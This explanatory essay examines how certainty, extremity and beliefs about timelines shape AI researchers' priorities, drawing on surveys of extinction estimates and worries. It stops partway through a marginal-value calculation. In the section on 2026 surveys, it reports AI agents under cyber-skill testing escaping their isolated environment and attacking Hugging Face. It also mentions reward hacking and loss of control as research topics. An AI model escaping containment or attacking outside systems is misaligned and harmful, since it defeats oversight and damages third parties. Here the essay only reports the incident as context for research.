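# How researchers' expectations of impact shape their choice of AI research priorities

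## Certainty, extremity and the near-term and long-term labels

Research on the effects and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers problems as different as data privacy, job losses, autonomous weapons and human extinction. Researchers, groups and funders cannot work on all of them, so they set research priorities for their time and money. Training, available jobs and taste influence these choices, as do expectations about impact, meaning views of what a problem will do to the world. Researchers disagree about these expectations and about which kind of impact should come first. Some favour certainty and want to work on impacts that are well established and well understood, while others favour extremity and want to work on impacts that would be very large and severe if they happened, even when nobody can say whether they will.

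One researcher might study a hiring system that an employer already uses to rank applicants. She can use its past decisions to check whether it scores women below equally qualified men. Another might study whether people could still correct or switch off a future AI system far more capable than they are. No such system exists, so he has to work with theory and with experiments on weaker models, whose results may not carry over.

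She is usually described as working on near-term AI and he on long-term AI. These labels are accurate, but they don't explain why either of them chose their problem. They study different AI systems, and the harms that concern them differ in when they would occur, how certain they are, and how severe they would be. Any of these differences could have decided the choice, as could something else, such as a conviction that society owes most to the people it treats worst, or a belief that powerful AI will arrive within a few years.

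### AI ethics and AI safety

The hiring researcher belongs to AI ethics, the research community focused on fairness, accountability and harms from AI systems in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system fails, these researchers examine the institutions that built and deployed it as well as its code. Their remedies include regulation and involving affected people in design.

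Her colleague belongs to AI safety, a research community that works to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially from advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller start its history with the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such concerns into a technical agenda. One problem it listed was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

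In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly focused on anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one community.

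### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, named the two sides in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). He called people who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who want it to go to radically transformative future AI "futurists". He dated the split to the period after the first predictions of human-level machines failed, when most AI researchers turned to narrow systems and came to distrust talk of general ones. The dispute intensified after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led more people to take the futurists seriously and other researchers objected that the subject distracted from discrimination and inequality.

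Baum's account of how each side reasons is more useful than the names. Some of his futurists want to build general intelligence as an intellectual goal. The rest start from ethics. They reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than there are lives today. Anything that could redirect civilisation then deserves attention, even if it is unlikely and centuries away. They come to AI only after this reasoning, as one candidate among several, and compare it with nuclear war and climate change rather than with hiring software.

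Presentists start from existing AI systems, and those who care about social effects ask how these systems affect people. According to Baum, many of the technical researchers avoid long-term AI because it is speculative and untestable and because they fear for their respectability, without considering social impact. If he is right, expectations of impact influence the ethical futurists much more directly than they influence many presentists. Baum based these generalisations on reading, observation and dealings with both factions, and did not count how many researchers fit them.

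His remedy was to redraw the line, with everyone who wants AI to benefit society on one side and those who pursue it purely for its intellectual merit on the other. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the near/long divide a mistake and gave each side a reason to read the other. Research directions, policies and collaborations that start now could shape long-term outcomes, and people who work on present harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term. *Bridging the gap* (Maas and Stix, 2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people cooperate on policy without sharing the reasons behind it.

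*Measuring the Machine* (2026) still divides researchers along near-term and long-term lines, into an ethics community mainly concerned with immediate impacts and a safety community concerned with existential threats.

### Four dimensions behind two words

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone doubted that "near" and "long" described the disagreement. They collected definitions from the literature and found that these mixed several things, sometimes within a single text. For example, a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today. It defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. An issue can meet both definitions, or neither if today's technology causes it twenty years from now.

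They separated four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether it concerns impacts that are relatively certain and well understood, or uncertain and speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether it concerns impacts at every scale, or gives priority to those that may be particularly large.

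Each of the four dimensions is a scale with a wide middle range, and a problem's position on one does not determine its position on the others. Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted issues on only the first two. The table below adds rough judgements on the other two for four problems.

| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a hiring system in use | Current | Immediate | High: an auditor can measure it | Limited for each applicant, but applicants are many |
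| Loss of control over future AI | Much more advanced | Date disputed, consequences possibly permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |
| Lasting inequality caused by today's systems | Current | Decades or longer | Mixed: present bias is measurable, its persistence is a guess | Possibly very large |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | Current and next-generation | Within about five years | Contested | Possibly over a million deaths |

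The old labels work well enough for the first two rows, which are the standard clusters. Lasting inequality does not fit them because the technology is near-term and the effect is long-term, so a researcher who asks about it does not clearly belong to either group. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and they suspect that the two labels have led researchers to neglect the question. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* outlines how algorithmic bias, technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today.

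In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reserve "long-term" for impacts that many future generations would feel, and suggest a hundred years as a threshold for the far future. A generation of worse inequality would be bad but would not meet that threshold. Something would have to keep the arrangement in place for longer, and showing that a combination of pressures could do so is weaker than showing that it will. The example shows that the labels leave a gap, but not yet that the gap contains a problem on the scale that futurists have in mind.

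AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks also don't fit the clusters, because their impact would be both extreme and soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The financial threshold is far easier to reach, so the count of 18 combines outcomes of very different extremity, and the probabilities are expert judgements rather than observations. Even so, people with such expectations can work on catastrophic risks without looking beyond the next five years.

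Institutions do not fit neatly into the clusters either. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, with current systems and immediate effects, as one would expect. Their plot shows the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford and by reputation a long-term group, as mostly concerned with long-term impacts, but from AI at every level of capability, including today's.

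### Meanings and motivations

Two of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, capabilities and impacts, concern time: how far the technology has advanced, and when people feel the effect. Either is a fair reading of "near-term", so two people can use the phrase to mean different things without noticing. The other two, certainty and extremity, describe how well anyone can predict an impact and the nature of that impact. Because these don't concern time, Prunkl and Whittlestone think they are better understood as motivations for choosing one problem over another.

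They support this with public statements. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, wrote that, other things equal, it was more interested in AI developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply. A research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced a focus on extreme risks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng emphasized certainty instead. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, asking how anyone could work productively on that problem when nobody has set foot there.

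This evidence is a handful of quotations, and the paper is a conceptual analysis. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not survey or interview anyone, or measure anyone's motives. By "motivation" they mean a reason that would make a choice understandable, whether or not it caused the choice. Their four dimensions also leave out at least one good reason for a research priority, which is neglect. They say they work mostly on the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term systems, primarily because others have neglected those issues.

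Certainty can also refer to either how likely an impact is or how well it is understood, and an impact may be almost sure to happen but poorly understood, or improbable but understood in detail. Ng's remark also expresses doubt about tractability, meaning how much of a problem additional work can be expected to solve. Prunkl and Whittlestone use his remark first as an appeal to certainty and, a little later, as an example of scepticism about whether anyone can work productively on advanced AI. Doubts about understanding and tractability can lead to different research choices, because poor understanding of an impact can be a reason to study it, whereas expecting study to achieve nothing is a reason to do something else.

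### Why extremity and certainty pull apart

The most extreme impacts that people expect from AI have not happened. There are no records of a lost struggle for control over a superhuman system, so anyone who studies the possibility must rely on theory, extrapolation and analogy. The researcher who studies hiring has records because the harm has already happened. Researchers therefore usually have to choose between studying the largest stakes and having solid evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe these two aims as "somewhat in tension" and suggest that this is perhaps a central driver of the divide between the communities, though this remains uncertain without data on researchers' motives.

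The tension between certainty and extremity is only a tendency, and some questions have fairly high stakes and enough connection to current systems for researchers to make progress on them. The University of Cambridge piece looks for such questions in the next 5 to 15 years. It bases its argument on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. Work on present harms tends to come after the damage, as when concern about racial bias in parole algorithms followed publicised failures. Work on human-level AI can be so abstract that it gives little guidance for decisions today. The piece does little to show that a window of 5 to 15 years avoids both problems rather than suffering a little from each.

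Other beliefs also affect priorities, including normative beliefs about what matters. A person may hold that we owe more to people alive today than to future people, or that the worst off come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone with the second view to work on fairness or social justice whatever they think about certainty and extremity. This seems too quick, because people need beliefs about the world as well as a moral principle to choose a research problem. Baum points out that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some futurists to set racial bias aside in favour of future generations.

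Prunkl and Whittlestone name several empirical beliefs that can shape priorities. Researchers who expect AI to advance quickly or in jumps have reason to prepare for advanced systems urgently, while those who expect slow progress have reason to deal with today's problems first. Researchers also differ over how severe particular harms are and how far anyone can forecast or influence the future. A priority alone does not reveal which of these beliefs lies behind it. For example, AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog on automated decision-making, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but concentrates on current and near-future ones.

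In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from failures. This gives qualified support to the empirical half of Prunkl and Whittlestone's list. One reservation is that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Another is that what gets researched depends on how much present harm people would leave unattended to make extinction less likely, and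 two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can still disagree about that.

### The 2016 exchange over superintelligence

In a 2016 dispute, people argued about dates while disagreeing about something else. In March, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, arranged a survey of 193 fellows of AAAI, a scholarly society for AI. The only question was when we will achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni regarded 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In September he published the result as evidence that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

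The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that the survey covered when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that Bostrom's book explicitly does not depend on a breakthrough being close, and asked, in effect, whether we should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. The same replies would have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom's own survey had asked leading researchers about consequences, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or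 extremely bad for humanity.

Etzioni answered that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had supplied some. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but that it was neither urgent nor imminent.

Etzioni and Russell had the same technology in mind, both thought it was more than 25 years off, and both accepted it as a legitimate concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today. Dafoe and Russell argued for starting early because deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives might be irreversible, and because no one had solved the problem since the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated it in 1960. Etzioni's call for data suggests that he preferred certainty,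 though he never explained why a risk he accepted over a 50-year horizon did not justify work now. In his survey, he asked the fellows when the technology would arrive, but not whether research begun in 2016 was likely to reduce the danger.

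## What AI researchers expect AI to do

Etzioni asked researchers about dates, and later survey teams also asked about consequences. The two largest recent surveys seem to give conflicting results. In one, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers for their greatest worry about AI, and about one in thirty named existential risk. In the other, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, and about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

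### One greatest worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers on an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 people and did not pay participants. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and a quarter worked in the United States.

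The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people replied in their own words. The team then assigned each reply by hand to up to three of about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Hype was at 5.1% and bias at 4.5%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%.

That count is narrow. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how she did most of the coding and warns that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". A larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling advanced AI or about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people want it to. Three smaller categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories add up to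 12%, which is an upper limit on the share of replies raising any of these concerns because one reply can appear in several categories.

The categories also record the kind of harm respondents had in mind but not its scale. "Malicious use" could mean a voice-cloning scam or an engineered virus, and Karanam notes that few respondents gave specific cases. The list therefore cannot show how many researchers worry most about an extreme impact.

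O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable, but did not define the term. In response, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who disagreed. Researchers' expectations of AI are therefore linked to their fears about it, although the comparison cannot show which came first. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the expectation does not lead to a single attitude.

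Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI at least balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. But a majority objected that the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities, so researchers' own expectations may influence those priorities less than their employers' plans do.

### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its October 2023 survey. The survey team contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered them payment, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

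AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

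In both waves, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The general version did not specify a time frame or mechanism. Another covered only catastrophes that follow from a human inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The median and mean in the table below come from the general version.

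| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on the version | 51%, all versions combined |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 86% | 83% |
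| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled in fourteen months, but opinion moved much less, and the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version had already done so.

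The wording of the question has a similar effect. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about losing control, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, and similar shares gave at least 10% (51% and 47%), so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, readers should not treat 5% and 10% as two distinct findings.

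Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level machines, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

### Why the two pictures differ

A researcher might put the chance that AI will one day destroy or permanently disempower humanity at 5%, mainly because she sees no way to rule it out, yet worry most about voice-cloning scams, which she is almost certain will defraud more people every year. If the UCL team asked for her greatest worry, she would name the scams and be among the 97% who did not name existential risk. If AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction, she would say 5% and be among the majority who gave it at least that chance. She could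 give both answers without contradicting herself.

The UCL question measures how a risk ranks against a person's other worries, while the AI Impacts question measures how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a researcher who worries most about fraud sees a new result and raises her estimate of another risk from 5% to 10%. Her answer to AI Impacts would change, but her answer to the UCL team would still be fraud. If banks then found a way to stop voice scams, she would give the UCL team a new greatest worry, and her answer to AI Impacts would stay the same.

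AI Impacts' questionnaire also lists eleven scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The same sample gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it is especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and their data cannot separate these because each scenario gets a single rating.

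The Delphi study described earlier shows the same thing. Its experts saw a real chance of catastrophe in most of the risks, and their answers varied widely when they named their top three concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, just ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5%. People who consider many risks serious will spread their votes even when they can choose three.

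This explanation works well for someone who says 5%, but less well for the 26% of respondents in December 2024 who gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 25% chance. One would expect many of them to name it as their greatest worry, yet only 3.4% of the UCL sample did so five months earlier, or 12% on the most generous count. Some may have been thinking of the distant future, since the general version of the question sets no date, or of disempowerment rather than death. Some may have written down a number without much thought. The samples also differ, because UCL's included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, while AI Impacts wrote only to authors at leading AI venues. Nobody has tested these explanations by asking the same researchers both questions.

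Other evidence also suggests that these forecasts are unreliable. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would beat humans at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. These sound like nearly the same event, but in 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. The way a question is presented probably affects AI researchers too, though perhaps less.

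### What each side says about the other's question

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. In their view, it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and asking for one probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that the survey's questions don't allow for other ways of framing risk or concern.

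Grace and colleagues largely accept the criticism about foresight, writing that their respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting and that their answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. They still consider the answers useful evidence, because few people know the technology better. The criticism about other framings is too strong, since the survey's eleven scenarios include bias, inequality and misinformation, and respondents could add their own.

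AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the extinction figures by pointing to their consistency. Everyone who finished the questionnaire got two questions about outcomes like extinction, with four different wordings across the sample, and the medians were all 5% except for one of 10%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase, but all four wordings raised extinction with people who might never have mentioned it themselves. An open question like UCL's avoids this prompting.

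People who already fear AI may also be more willing to fill in such a survey, and this can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before the event began, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents and saying little about the subject in advance. Only 10.3% of its 2023 sample said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so people who already feared AI are unlikely to have dominated the sample, though 85% of those invited never answered.

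The UCL survey has a weakness too, mostly in its conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread and cause trouble much as earlier technologies did. But a list of greatest worries cannot establish what people think AI will become, and half of the same respondents called AGI inevitable. Portfolio makes the milder point that the 3% does not refute AI Impacts' numbers, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems. Karanam seems to accept something like this when she says the replies are valuable for what they show about current perceptions, not as predictions. Her colleagues also caution against reading too much into their results and assume some self-selection.

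### Where researchers disagree, and why

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report with a survey of 475 respondents. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of them were in academia and 53% were in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the survey's findings that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

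The 76% who were sceptical about scaling are compatible with the half of UCL's respondents who thought AGI inevitable, because someone can believe that AGI will come but will take new methods. We can also infer little from their answer about how dangerous they think AGI would be, since someone who doubts scaling may still expect a breakthrough in ten years and fear it. Dafoe and Russell had made a similar objection to Etzioni's poll.

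*AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, examines how beliefs about risk and benefit combine. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists was ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. This group, which fits neither the optimist nor the pessimist label, included 40.9% of the scientists and 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public.

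Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) On Field's account, some researchers dismiss the risk because they have never encountered the arguments for it. Consistent with this, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability.

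Neither result shows that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety, and those who find the first argument silly will stop there. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Each camp can therefore attribute the other's view to a lack of knowledge. To settle the matter, someone would have to teach the concepts to a random group of researchers and see whether their estimates change.

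### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues expected the people closest to AI to be less sure about it than people one step away. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He described a "certainty trough", a dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from a technology. Those who build and test the technology are uncertain about it because they have seen how messy the evidence is. People who depend on the technology or promote it but produce none of the evidence, such as programme managers, are less uncertain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a rival technology.

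In AI, the people at a middle distance from the technology would be executives, investors and commentators who speak confidently about systems that other people build. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the related saying that "distance lends enchantment", and that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain.

Their data do not establish this, because they mostly asked people about their worries and opinions rather than how sure they were. The wide range of worries shows that researchers differ from one another, but each researcher could still be certain. Answers to one question do show uncertainty. Asked which texts and images companies may use to train AI, 25% of the British public said "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. The public's uncertainty is consistent with the theory, but also with the simpler explanation that most people have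 never thought about training data.

The other surveys add only a little evidence. Someone can be ambivalent, as Bao and colleagues define it, and still be completely confident that AI will do both great good and great harm. AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes closer to measuring individual doubt. In it, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which fits the near edge of the trough. Finding the dip would require asking executives and investors the same questions, which none of these surveys did. The samples also include few of the people nearest to AI research. Three-quarters of the UCL sample worked outside companies and government, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts' team thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it draws on.

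### Surveys from 2026

All the large surveys of AI researchers predate the events of 2026. The UCL team finished its survey in July 2024 and AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, so the newest extinction estimates were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill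 us all?* (2026). His estimate is much more alarming than the same number from a typical AI Impacts respondent, because it covers ten years rather than all time.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. The interviewees all chose to speak. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented.

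Two surveys took place in 2026, but neither replaces the older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what they expect AI to be able to do and by when. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

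Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% misaligned AI. The last figure is hard to compare with UCL's 3.4%. It represents 21 people, who chose from a few broad options instead of answering in their own words, and misalignment need not end in extinction. The change of format alone could produce much of the difference, so the two figures don't show that researchers became more worried over the summer.

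### Important problems that researchers do not put first

AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who wanted more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. The questionnaire defined safety research as any AI research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities, so these answers could reflect support for auditing hiring systems as well as for work on extreme risks. In 2023, half of the respondents were shown bias in AI as one of the examples, and it made no difference to their answers. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety could therefore both ask for more and mean different projects. The question also didn't ask which other research should shrink to make room.

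Other survey questions bear more directly on which problems researchers choose to work on. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents about this problem. In 2023, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. On the whole, though, they did not think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. A researcher can believe that a problem is very important and still expect to achieve more by spending the next year on an easier one.

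## From an expected impact to a choice of problem

### Importance and a way to attack

In 1964, the biologist Peter Medawar wrote that research is "the art of the soluble" and that good scientists "study the most important problems they think they can solve". The lines come from his review of a book by Arthur Koestler, according to the reference site Today in Science History. In a longer excerpt quoted in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008), Medawar argued that a scientist's job is to solve problems, not merely to grapple with them. He said this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research.

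Richard Hamming, a retired Bell Labs scientist, went further in a 1986 talk later published as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008). He said that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity in his day, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He did not consider these problems important, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them.

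Medawar treated importance and solubility as separate properties, whereas Hamming included solubility in his definition of "important". The AI researchers who called Russell's problem very important without putting it first used the word in Medawar's sense. Andrew Ng's question about overpopulation on Mars is closer to Hamming's sense.

Both properties change as knowledge grows. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2024) model questions as points on a line, where answering one question helps people guess the answers to nearby questions. The most useful discoveries are a moderate distance from existing knowledge. Closer questions are easy, but people could already guess the answers. Very distant ones are hard, and their answers are of little immediate use because nobody knows enough about the questions around them. They find that researchers left to themselves choose questions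 too close to existing knowledge. A funder can sometimes do better by paying for a "moonshot", a distant discovery that lets later researchers fill in the gap behind it. In the model, this helps only if society is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. Medawar's rule may therefore suit a single career better than a whole field, since somebody has to do the early work that makes a hard problem soluble.

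### The value of one more researcher

A researcher choosing between two problems has to weigh each problem's importance against its tractability, or how easily it can be solved. Effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with limited resources, usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the amount of harm at stake, which can be as simple as the number of people a problem would affect. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives.

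Neglectedness matters because research tends to have diminishing returns. The first people to study a problem find the easy results, and later researchers have to work harder for each advance. A common model is logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from 100 to 200 researchers then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

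Let n be the number of researchers already at work. With logarithmic returns, the share of the problem they solve is k × ln(n) plus a constant, where k measures tractability. Each doubling solves about 0.7 × k of the problem, since the natural logarithm of 2 is roughly 0.7. The slope of this curve is k/n, which is the share that one more researcher solves. Multiplying it by the scale of the harm and the probability that the harm occurs gives the marginal value of that researcher, meaning the good that she adds to what others already do:

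marginal value = scale × probability × k/n

The table below uses invented numbers to apply the formula to two problems. Problem A resembles a harm from systems already in use, and problem B resembles a catastrophe that may never happen.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| People affected if the harm occurs | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Probability of the harm | 100% | 1% |
| Tractability (k) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
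| Researchers already at work (n) | 1,000 | 500 |
| People spared by one more researcher, on average | 1,000 | 1,600 |

One more researcher on A solves 0.1/1,000, or one ten-thousandth, of a problem that affects 10 million people, so she spares about 1,000 of them. B has an expected 80 million victims (1% of 8 billion). One more researcher on B solves 0.01/500, or one fifty-thousandth, of the problem, so she spares 1,600 people in expectation.

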